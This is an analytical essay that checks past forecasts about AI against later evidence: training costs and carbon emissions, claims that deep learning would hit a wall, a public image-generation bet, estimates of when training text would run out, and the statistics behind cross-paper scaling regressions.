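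Other writers made the mistake worse by treating the search as the training of a single model. Once the search had found the design, Google needed only 120 chip-hours and about $40 to train a medium-sized Evolved Transformer. The training emitted about 2.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide, roughly 120,000 times less than the circulated estimate.

### Google's counter-forecast

Patterson and colleagues also made a forecast of their own. They described four practices that reduce the energy or carbon needed to train a model of a given quality, and measured the gains by comparing the original transformer, trained on a 2017 setup, with an equally good model from 2021:

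- A more efficient network design, called Primer, cut the computation 4.2-fold.
- Chips built for AI cut energy use about 14-fold compared with a 2016 graphics chip.
- An efficient cloud data centre saved a further factor of 1.4 on cooling and other overheads.
- Running the job in Oklahoma, where Google could get very clean electricity, cut emissions about 9-fold.

Together, these practices reduced energy use 83-fold and emissions 747-fold in four years. Patterson and colleagues predicted that if the whole field adopted them, total emissions from training would level off and then shrink before 2030.

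The gains look larger from this starting point than they would from the V100, the newer chip that Thompson and colleagues assumed in their forecast. GPT-3 is a better baseline because OpenAI trained it on V100s. Google's GLaM, a language model from 2021, outperformed GPT-3 with 2.8 times less electricity and 14 times lower emissions. Most of the carbon saving came from cleaner power, which would not reduce a $100 billion bill.

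A larger problem is that all the measured savings come from comparing an older model with a newer one that is at least as good, while developers kept building much more ambitious models. The table's figures for the first two models come from Patterson and colleagues, and the others are estimates that Masley collected.

| Model | Year | Electricity (gigawatt-hours) | Carbon dioxide (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
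| GPT-3 | 2020 | 1.3 | 552 |
| GLaM | 2021 | 0.46 | 40 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 51 to 62 | 5,200 to 15,000 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 310 | 154,000 |

In early 2022, GLaM was good evidence that emissions might fall. Within four years, however, the largest known run emitted about 280 times as much as GPT-3. Electricity use grew about 240-fold while compute grew 1,600-fold, so efficiency improved by roughly 40% a year, the same rate that Masley gives for the energy efficiency of hardware. That would have held energy use steady if compute had also grown 40% a year, but compute grew several times faster.

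The forecast would have been wrong even if xAI had used cleaner power. It depended on everyone following the four practices, and xAI's gas turbines clearly broke one of them. But in Google's Oklahoma data centre, at the carbon intensity Patterson and colleagues gave for GLaM, Grok 4 would still have emitted about 27,000 tonnes, around 50 times as much as GPT-3.

Patterson and colleagues had some evidence from inside Google that machine learning's energy use was under control before the boom in chatbots. They measured one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021, and each time machine learning took 10 to 15% of the company's energy. Google's total consumption was growing every year, so machine learning's energy use was still rising, but no faster than the rest of the company's.

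The forecast runs to 2030 and nobody publishes total emissions from training, so it can't be fully judged yet. The largest runs are only part of the total, and the Claude models of 2026 show that a frontier model needn't be as large as Grok 4. At Grok 4's energy use per FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 62 gigawatt-hours. Emissions could still fall by the end of the decade if runs stayed at that size and moved to cleaner grids. But the forecast was that emissions would level off first, and the evidence so far points to a steep rise.

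In the September 2022 talk *Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning*, Patterson (2022) called both the $100 billion forecast and Lohn and Musser's GDP comparison "Malthusian", after the economist who expected population to outrun the food supply. The criticism is fair in one respect, because Thompson and colleagues held efficiency fixed while demand grew. Patterson and colleagues measured efficiency carefully but made nearly the opposite mistake, paying too little attention to how fast demand would grow.

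### What electricity totals can show

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026). In November 2026 it projected that their use would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, and that AI facilities would account for about three-quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*).

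These totals don't refute the forecast by Patterson and colleagues, which was about training. Data centres also store files, stream video and run finished models for users. At Google from 2019 to 2021, running models took three-fifths of the energy used for machine learning, and training took the rest. Data centres' total consumption could double because people used AI much more, even if training had stopped growing. Carbon emissions can also fall while electricity use rises, if the power gets cleaner.

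Patterson and colleagues used the same kind of total when it supported their argument, noting that data centres' energy use rose by only 6% between 2010 and 2018 while computing capacity grew by 550%. Like the IEA's projection, the 6% figure is weak evidence about the energy used for training, and it was a poor guide to the years that followed.

For scale, Microsoft used 10.8 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2020, and training GPT-3 in its data centres took about 0.012% of that. Training Grok 4 would have taken almost 3% of the same total. A single training run was still small compared with a large company's total consumption, but it was no longer negligible.

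Electricity supply may be a tighter limit than price or carbon. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading machine in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. Running all year, it would use about 79 terawatt-hours, or 8% of what the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use. The agency says delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment are already holding back construction, and planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what their grids can support. A company that can easily afford the electricity for a training run may still wait years for a connection.

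## Did scaling hit a wall or run out of data?

Scaling had neither hit a wall nor run out of data by December 2026. Language models improved greatly after March 2022, when Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. Developers also trained on more good text than Villalobos and colleagues had thought existed. But Marcus was right about several of the models' weaknesses, and the returns to computing power still diminish on the measure researchers were using when he wrote.

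### Marcus's claims

Much of Marcus's Nautilus essay describes the systems of its day, and most of that description was accurate. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus pointed out that AI had still not replaced any radiologists. He also described prompting GPT-3 with a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die.

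He warned that if scaling didn't produce safe driverless cars, tens of billions of dollars of investment could come to nothing. He gave no date, so there is little to score.

His claim about scaling limits is easier to test. He wrote that in models even larger than GPT-3, scaling was starting to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. The claim about reasoning was outdated within about a year. METR compares models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimates a horizon of 9 seconds for GPT-3 and about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, mostly in software.

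GPT-4 is the fairest test of Marcus's 2022 essay, because OpenAI used roughly 45 to 130 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. A reader of Marcus's newsletter later objected that a significant advance had come only a year after the essay.

Marcus's case is stronger for the period after GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning. So enlarging text predictors was not the only source of progress, and perhaps not the main one. But reasoning models are still deep learning and use a lot of compute, so their success is poor evidence that deep learning hit a wall.

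Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. In February 2026 the leading model on METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of 14.5 hours at a 50% success rate but only about an hour at 80%. The gap may be wider in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google released about their own internal AI use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. These figures measure how consistently a model finishes its work, not how truthful it is, so they support only part of what Marcus wrote. Reliability has still improved since GPT-3, which had a horizon of 2 seconds at 80%.

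He also wrote that deep learning on its own struggled "even in domains as orderly as arithmetic". That was true in 2022, and it stayed true of models that had to answer immediately. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested how many steps of looking up and adding two-digit numbers models could complete in a single turn. Without written working, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four. Its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

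### Symbols and new games

Marcus recommended hybrid AI, which would combine neural networks with symbolic methods. Symbolic methods use explicit codes to stand for things and rules to operate on those codes, as algebra and ordinary computer programs do. Marcus's best recent evidence was a 2021 competition in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map for each game, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by a score of three to one. He suspected that deep learning did badly because players couldn't memorise the map and had to reason about unfamiliar situations.

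ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests a similar ability. It puts a system into small interactive worlds without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model keep notes as it plays, and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the surrounding software. That is a reasonable explanation for the 37-point gain, but not for the 62.7% the model scored with the standard software. In November a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard software and 100% with the adapted software.

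So deep learning did learn to handle unfamiliar games, which counts against Marcus's explanation of the NetHack result. But it did so partly by writing symbols. ARC Prize observed that Astra kept a compact symbolic model of each world in its notes, recording where objects were and what each control did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system impressive and the discovery "*extraordinarily* vindicating". He also said that nobody outside OpenAI knew much about how it worked or how robust the ability was, and he expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks.

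How much credit he deserves depends on what "hybrid" means. In 2022 he counted AlphaGo as a hybrid, which combined a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves. By a definition that broad, a model that writes and runs programs is also a hybrid, and his forecast was right. But he was also arguing against people who expected symbolic behaviour to emerge from deep learning and large amounts of data. If Astra learned to write its notes through training, they were right too. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether it did.

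Marcus has conceded little. In his retrospective *Two years later*, he wrote that he would "absolutely raise the same concerns". GPT-4 could not have refuted his broader claim that scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence, but his narrower claim that the models of 2022 might already be hitting scaling limits was wrong.

### The image bet

Part of the same dispute led to a public bet. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. This is a problem of compositionality, or combining parts in the way a description specifies. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected a few months of research to fix most such problems. The commenter Vitor thought that truly solving them might be as hard as building general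 intelligence.

They bet $100. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image model five prompts:

- a stained-glass image of a library, where a woman has a key-carrying raven on her shoulder
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
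- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would get ten attempts at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 |
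| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 (Alexander) or 1 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Surge AI) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander) or 4 (a LessWrong post) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

Alexander declared victory after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. His readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to label data, had its staff check the images. They accepted only the cat. In the January 2024 check, Surge's founder Edwin Chen wrote that DALL-E 3 was close to winning but still failed at bells on tails and foxes in lipstick (Chen, in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*). By December 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* reported that Imagen 3 got everything right except the raven. GPT-4o then got all five images right at the first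 attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

Alexander won the bet, but his original forecast of a few months was far too optimistic. Metaculus forecasters were also too optimistic. On *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), they put the chance of a win in 2023 at 90%, but it didn't happen that year.

The result doesn't show that scale was responsible either, because the terms allowed any model, however its developers had built it. Marcus raised a different objection in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar scenes. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, among them a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four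 times in a row.

Memorising the prompts can't be the whole explanation. Marcus reported that GPT-4o also drew a scene that wasn't one of the five, in which a scientist in a nightclub held up a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. But he was right that five prompts are too few to establish mastery, and Alexander found a harder one that GPT-4o got wrong. Marcus predicted that simple failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison posted a ChatGPT picture of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle (Willison (2026)). One good picture can't refute the prediction, which has a year left to run.

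### Why text was supposed to run out

Villalobos and colleagues made a numerical forecast, which makes it easier to see where it went wrong. To estimate the stock of high-quality text, they began with sources they could measure. For example, the web held up to 170 million scientific papers, or about a trillion words at 6,000 words each. They made similar estimates for digitised books and public computer code. These three sources supplied 30 to 50% of the text in existing training sets, and selected web pages supplied most of the rest. They used that share to estimate a total stock of about 9 trillion words, with a range from 4.6 to 17 trillion. They expected this stock to grow by 4 or 5% a year, in line with the world economy.

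The largest training set in October 2022 had about 2 trillion words, and training sets were doubling every 16 months. At that rate, the largest would reach 9 trillion words in just under three years. The full simulation put the median date of exhaustion somewhat earlier, in mid-2024 if training sets kept growing at their historical rate and in early 2024 if they grew in proportion to the square root of available compute, as DeepMind's scaling rule implies.

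Training sets reached the size Villalobos and colleagues had predicted almost exactly on time. KubeDojo's *The Data Exhaustion Limit* records that Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 after training it on more than 15 trillion tokens. At about 0.8 words per token, that is about 12 trillion words, more than the central estimate of all the high-quality text in existence. Meta still had not run out of text, so Villalobos and colleagues had badly underestimated the supply.

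In June 2024 Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of the stock of text from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave two main reasons. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could make better training material than books and papers, which increased the estimate fivefold. Models could also train on the same text several times and learn nearly as much from each pass, which increased it by another factor of two to five. In Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, Sevilla said the first estimate had counted only text from reputable, edited sources. Stanford's annual AI Index was still repeating the old warning after Epoch AI had abandoned it.

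In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues rightly listed better filtering of low-quality text among the things that could upset their forecast. Training sets kept growing as they assumed, so the forecast was tested, and its date was wrong because the stock of text was much larger than they had estimated. At the growth rate they assumed, the fivefold correction for web pages would have added about three years, even without any repetition of data.

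The new forecast puts an 80% chance on developers using up all the text between 2026 and 2032. The date depends heavily on how much text they use to train each model. A developer who follows DeepMind's rule would use up the stock around 2028, in a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. One who trains a smaller model on far more text, to make it cheaper to run, would use up the stock sooner.

The 2026 Claude models don't seem to be near the limit of available text. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens under DeepMind's rule. With ten times as much text per parameter, roughly as in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, it needs about 58 trillion, a fifth of the estimated stock. These figures probably overstate the need because they assume that all the compute is used for a single pass through the text.

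### What developers did about data

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying the world had reached "peak data", and Elon Musk as saying AI had exhausted all human data. Those statements are hard to reconcile with an estimate of 300 trillion tokens. However, a developer may run short of useful text on a particular subject long before running out of text in general.

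Private text was one possible source of more training data. In the 2024 version of the paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each held around a quadrillion tokens. But using people's messages would violate their privacy, and the text is scattered among competing companies. Even if one developer could get all of it, the extra supply would last only about a year and a half at the current rate of growth.

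Developers made more use of synthetic data, text generated by other models. In June 2023 Microsoft's small model Phi-1 learned to program well from artificial textbooks and exercises. But researchers showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on one another's output can degrade. That year, Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic data had reliably improved models only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding.

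A computer can check the answers in those fields, which is also why reinforcement learning works well there. It can run a model's attempts at a programming problem against a set of tests, so nobody has to write out the solutions. Reinforcement learning therefore lets developers turn compute into new training material, which the 2022 forecast mentioned only as an uncertain possibility.

It works less well where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example. Training material may therefore remain scarce for work that depends on judgement, even with plenty of text left on the web.

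### Are returns still diminishing?

They are, if the measure is how well a model predicts text. Researchers call the error in these predictions the loss. It is low when the model gave a high probability to the word or piece of a word that actually came next. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a version of DeepMind's results in which

loss = 1070 × compute^(−0.155) + 1.7

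No model can remove the 1.7, because people's writing is never fully predictable. Ten times as much compute cuts the rest by about 30%, and halving the rest takes nearly 90 times as much.

Measured by loss, the returns to extra compute look very poor. On this curve, a 1,600-fold increase in compute, from GPT-3's level to Grok 4's, lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.78. The typical probability the model gives the correct next token rises from about 14% to 17%, and even a perfect predictor would reach only 18%. The actual models also differ in their methods and data, so these figures show only what extra compute would do by itself.

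Marcus objected in 2022 that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, so that a falling loss might overstate progress. But loss can also understate it. Sinha and colleagues give a simple reason. Suppose a task consists of many steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing *n* steps is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The longest task that the model can complete with a success rate *s* is then

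length = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement on a single-step test, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer. Customers who pay for finished work will care much more about how long a task the model can complete.

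The formula changes the value of reducing errors but not the compute required. Going from 99% to 99.9% per-step accuracy still means removing nine errors out of ten. If errors per step followed the loss curve above, that would take almost three million times as much compute. Thompson and colleagues could accept the whole argument and still say that each tenfold gain was ruinously expensive.

The formula alone can't explain how quickly time horizons have grown. On standard estimates of compute and algorithmic progress, effective compute grew 14-fold a year. At that rate, the removable part of the loss falls by a third each year, and time horizons would grow about 1.5-fold. But Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year. Either models' errors on practical tasks have fallen much faster than their errors in predicting text, or models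 have become better at catching their mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. In their main experiment, they gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then named words one at a time while the models kept a running total of the numbers. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first word. But within 15 turns, even the best model tested without reasoning, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones.

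The models also made more mistakes the longer they worked. To find out why, the researchers added mistakes to the record of a model's earlier answers. The model then made more mistakes in its later answers, apparently because it had learned to continue text in the style in which it began. Making the model bigger didn't fix this, but having it reason before each answer did. Size and reasoning therefore helped in different ways, and a forecast that considered only size would have missed the benefit of reasoning.

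### How solid is the evidence of progress?

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence that useful returns haven't diminished, and their trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to account for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

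A long horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any job of that length. If failures came only from small, independent errors, the formula would put a model's horizon at 80% success at about a third of its horizon at 50%. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was about a fourteenth, probably because some short tasks are hard for models and some long ones are easy, so the average hides large differences between kinds of work.

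METR's November tests show one such difference. Models usually matched or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. But when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may be limited to programming and mathematics.

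Those fields, at least, show no sign yet of a slowdown. In a separate study of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before (EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026)). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. METR thought AI's own contribution to research had probably caused much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic had redacted parts of the report.

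### Thompson's later position

In 2020 Thompson warned of stagnation from diminishing returns. He still believes in diminishing returns, but *Meek Models*, which he co-wrote, argued in 2025 that progress would continue and spread, because a developer who spends vastly more than everyone else will end up with only slightly better models.

The paper compares two hypothetical developers who each start with $1,000 of computing. One always spends $1,000 per model, while the other increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from annual improvements of 1.4-fold in hardware and 2.8-fold in algorithms, which the 2020 projections had left out. With the paper's figures, the second developer's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is spending around $340 million on each model, but its advantage has shrunk to about 0.09 because both developers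 are approaching the same minimum loss.

The supporting evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best commercial models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens were catching up with the best at any price. But the gap between small open models and the leading models seemed to be constant or even growing. They describe the data as inconclusive.

A newer result fits their argument. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the same series as ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar visual puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, an entrant in that year's competition, scored 91.25% on the test with a system that anyone can download and run offline. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. Competitors can specialise in one kind of puzzle, though, so this doesn't show that cheap general-purpose models are catching up equally fast.

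Gundlach and colleagues were also unsure whether their model would still hold for the methods developers now use. It assumes that every developer trains models to predict the same body of human text. With reinforcement learning and synthetic data, a rich developer can train models on material that others don't have and give them abilities that hardly appear in human writing, so there may be no common limit at which other developers can catch up.

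Long tasks are a further difficulty because small differences in accuracy compound. Two models that get 99% and 99.5% of steps right score almost the same on single questions, but on a 100-step task with no chance to correct a mistake, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 61%. In the paper's own calculations, the big spender also keeps its advantage longer on tasks with more steps.

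## Which modelling assumptions caused the errors?

Most of the numerical error in Thompson and colleagues' $100 billion estimate came from assuming a very steep exponent and leaving out progress in algorithms. Lohn and Musser's dates depended mainly on how fast they assumed compute would grow. The warning that AI progress would slow also relied on a few fixed tests to represent the whole field, so better numbers alone would not have made it correct.

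### The $100 billion estimate, one input at a time

The projection by Thompson and colleagues comes to $116 billion before rounding. It starts from a $1 million system with an 11.5% error rate. Each row below changes one input and keeps the others at their 2020 values.

| Input changed | 2020 value | New value | Cost of a 5% error rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | $116 billion | |
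| Exponent | 14 | 10.8 (2022 revision) | $8 billion | 14 times |
| Exponent | 14 | 9 (network operations) | $1.8 billion | 64 times |
| Starting error, still at $1 million | 11.5% | 9% | $3.7 billion | 31 times |
| Algorithmic progress over six years | None | 10 times every three years | $1.2 billion | 100 times |
| Algorithmic progress over six years | None | Doubling every nine months | $450 million | 256 times |
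| Computing per dollar, 2020 to 2026 | Unchanged | 12 times higher | $10 billion | 12 times |

The exponent matters most, although it doesn't produce the largest reduction in the table. Thompson and colleagues published the values 9 and 10.8, but their 13 hardware observations were compatible with anything from about 8 to 50. Across that range, the estimated cost runs from $800 million to $10²⁴. No plausible mistake in the other inputs would change the estimate nearly as much.

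Algorithmic progress comes second, and its effect grows with time. At Thompson and colleagues' own rate, it lowers the cost 100-fold over six years but less than fivefold over two. Ignoring it would therefore have caused little error in a forecast for 2022 but a large error in one for 2026.

The faster rate in the table comes from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). Their confidence interval for the doubling time, 4 to 25 months, implies that the cost would fall by a factor of 7 to 260,000 over six years. They also calculate that an estimate based on matching an old result, such as AlexNet's, can vary about tenfold with the difficulty of the result. If the result is easy, even old designs can match it with a bigger budget, so better algorithms seem to contribute little.

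If a system with a 9% error rate lies on the 2020 curve, it costs 31 times as much as one with 11.5%, and starting from it doesn't change the price of reaching 5%. A lower starting error reduces the forecast cost only if developers reached it more cheaply than the curve predicts, as Google did with CoCa. The starting-error row therefore mostly measures better methods, and combining it with the algorithmic gain would count some of the same progress twice.

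If the starting error stays at 11.5%, the 2022 exponent, Thompson and colleagues' rate of algorithmic progress and 2026 prices together reduce the projected cost from $116 billion to about $7 million. Many companies could pay that, yet nobody seems to have published a classifier with a 5% error rate. The corrected projection therefore looks too optimistic, probably because a power law lets the error rate keep falling towards zero instead of levelling off at a floor.

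In 2021 the headline forecast from Thompson's group was that reaching a 5% error rate would produce as much emissions as New York City does in a month. By April 2024 his co-author Gabriel Manso was using the same comparison for a 3% error rate, according to the Computing Community Consortium's blog (2024). On the revised curve, a 3% error rate would cost about $140 billion. Manso added that the projection assumes nobody does anything to prevent this outcome, and that researchers were trying many things. He described the forecast more fairly than the magazine article did, but his description also means that the forecast's assumption was already false.

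### The GDP date with slower growth

The date on which Lohn and Musser had the cost of a training run overtake US GDP follows from a short formula:

years = ln(GDP ÷ starting cost) ÷ ln(yearly growth in cost ÷ yearly growth in GDP)

At the end of 2021, the trendline implied a cost of $450 million. GDP was about $23 trillion under the forecast's assumption of 3% growth from the 2019 level, which is 51,000 times that cost. Compute on the trendline grows 11.5-fold a year, so at constant prices the cost would equal GDP after four and a half years, in June 2026. The same formula reproduces all three of the forecast's published dates to within two months.

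The next table replaces Lohn and Musser's inputs with measured ones: fivefold growth in compute, 49% more computing per dollar each year, and a lower starting cost. Sevilla and colleagues' trend for large models had reached only 8 × 10²³ FLOP by early 2022, which would cost $4.2 million at Lohn and Musser's price.

| Cost at the end of 2021 | Yearly growth in compute | Growth in computing per dollar | Cost passes US GDP |
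|---|---|---|---|
| $450 million | 11.5 times | None | June 2026 (published) |
| $450 million | 11.5 times | Doubling every two years | May 2027 (published) |
| $4.2 million | 11.5 times | None | Mid-2028 |
| $450 million | 5 times | None | Late 2028 |
| $450 million | 5 times | 49% a year | Early 2031 |
| $4.2 million | 5 times | None | Late 2031 |
| $4.2 million | 5 times | 49% a year | Early 2035 |

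Slower growth in compute alone moves the date by more than two years, and the lower starting point alone moves it by two. All three corrections together move it by almost nine years. Compute growth of four- to sixfold a year, Epoch AI's range, gives dates between 2033 and 2038. As a check, starting from Grok 4's cost of $490 million in July 2025 and assuming costs grow 3.5-fold a year gives 2034.

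A tenfold error in cost moves the date by almost two years at the measured pace of growth, compared with only 11 months at the trendline's pace. Falling prices delayed Lohn and Musser's date by less than a year at most, but they delay it by more than three years with measured growth and the lower starting cost.

The corrections delay the problem but don't remove it. On the measured trends, the cost of a single training run would reach that of the search for the Higgs boson in 2028 instead of May 2023, and that of a year of the Apollo programme in 2031. Lohn and Musser were therefore right that compute can't keep growing much faster than the economy. Their mistake was to test only a growth rate that was already out of date, so their analysis didn't show how long a slower rate could last.

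### What a regression across papers measures

Thompson and colleagues fitted their line to systems that different people had built in different years, with different designs, data and aims. The slope measures how error rates differ between published systems that used different amounts of compute. To predict the effect of adding compute, a developer would instead need to know how the error changes when everything else stays the same.

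An exponent estimated from systems with different designs can be far from the one that each design follows, depending on which versions are published. Suppose every design follows the same law, in which ten times as much compute cuts the error rate by 37%, an exponent of 5. A laboratory publishes a system that used 100 units of compute and gets 20% of images wrong. A new design then needs only a tenth of the compute for the same error rate. If its inventors publish a small version that used 10 units, it also gets 20% wrong, so a line through the two points is flat and compute appears to be useless. If they instead publish a large version that used 1,000 units, it gets 8% wrong, and the line gives an exponent of 2.5.

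Thompson and colleagues added the year of publication to the regression in one of their checks, which removes some of this bias. But this adjustment treats all systems published in the same year as equally well designed.

Errors in the compute figures also make the exponent too high. Many of the figures were rough estimates, and random errors in the variable on the horizontal axis make a fitted line too flat, which raises the exponent. The largest possible correction comes from predicting compute from performance instead, which is the right method if all the scatter comes from errors in the compute figures. This gives an exponent of about 6.4 (the share of variance explained, 0.45, divided by the original slope, 0.07). At that exponent, reaching a 5% error rate would cost about $200 million.

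Some of the scatter certainly came from differences in design, so 6.4 is probably too low, just as 14 is probably too high. The cost differs by a factor of about 550 depending on which is used, and the data are not enough to decide between them.

Erdil and Besiroglu built on Thompson and colleagues' own ImageNet dataset but separated the effects of compute, data and time. They left out networks that a computer had found by searching through many designs, because these probably scale differently. Their equation is approximately

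error = A ÷ compute^0.154 + B ÷ images^0.063

where A falls by about 15% a year as algorithms improve and B hardly changes. The part of the error that depends on compute shrinks with an exponent of 6.5 (1 ÷ 0.154), less than half of the 14 behind the $100 billion. The part that depends on data shrinks extremely slowly.

For a system built in 2020 with 10²³ FLOP and 300 million training images, the full equation predicts an error rate of about 11%. Unlimited compute would lower it only to about 9%, because the rest comes from the data term. By this equation, no amount of spending on compute alone would have reached 5%. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against using the equation far outside its range, and they needed extra statistical assumptions to estimate the effect of data at all. Wrong labels could also produce a term that looks like the data term. But the result shows that the same kind of evidence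 can support a completely different explanation of what was limiting image classifiers.

### How controlled experiments differ

In a controlled scaling experiment, one team trains the same design at many sizes, changing only the quantities it wants to study. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did this for language models in 2020, as did Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022. The researchers know the compute accurately because they choose it, and because the design stays the same, they can't mistake the effect of a better design for the effect of more compute.

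*Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) applied the method to ImageNet. Error followed a power law over more than a hundredfold range of compute, then levelled off, so the researchers used the form

error = a × (compute + d)^(−b) + c

The constant c is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and d accounts for even a trivial model getting some images right. The researchers took the levelling off in error as support for a performance ceiling on ImageNet. Their paper appeared four months before the magazine article, which extended a power law with no ceiling to an error rate of 1%.

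Data can also limit what a larger model achieves. In *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (Rosenfeld, 2021), enlarging a model lowered its error only to a level set by the size of the dataset, both for small images and for Wikipedia text. A curve with compute as its only variable can't show whether a model is too small or has too little data.

Controlled experiments can give the wrong answer, as loose regressions can. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams both ran controlled experiments but disagreed about how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more text. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the later explanations for Kaplan's result: the models were small, the parameter count left out the parameters that represent words, and the opening phase of training, when adjustments gradually get larger, was the same length for every model size. Lohn and Musser chose the size of their hypothetical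 GPT-4 but calculated its compute with the equations from Kaplan's experiments, which left it with far too little text for its size.

### Gwern's criticism and the reply

In July 2020 Gwern Branwen, the writer who later judged the image bet, attacked the paper for ignoring this work. He was amazed that researchers measuring how performance scales with compute would pass over precise experiments on that question and instead collect scattered results from unrelated papers. The paper discusses such studies only in its July 2022 revision, as Gwern pointed out when a reader later objected that it did cover them. The original bibliography doesn't include Kaplan's paper, which had come out six months earlier.

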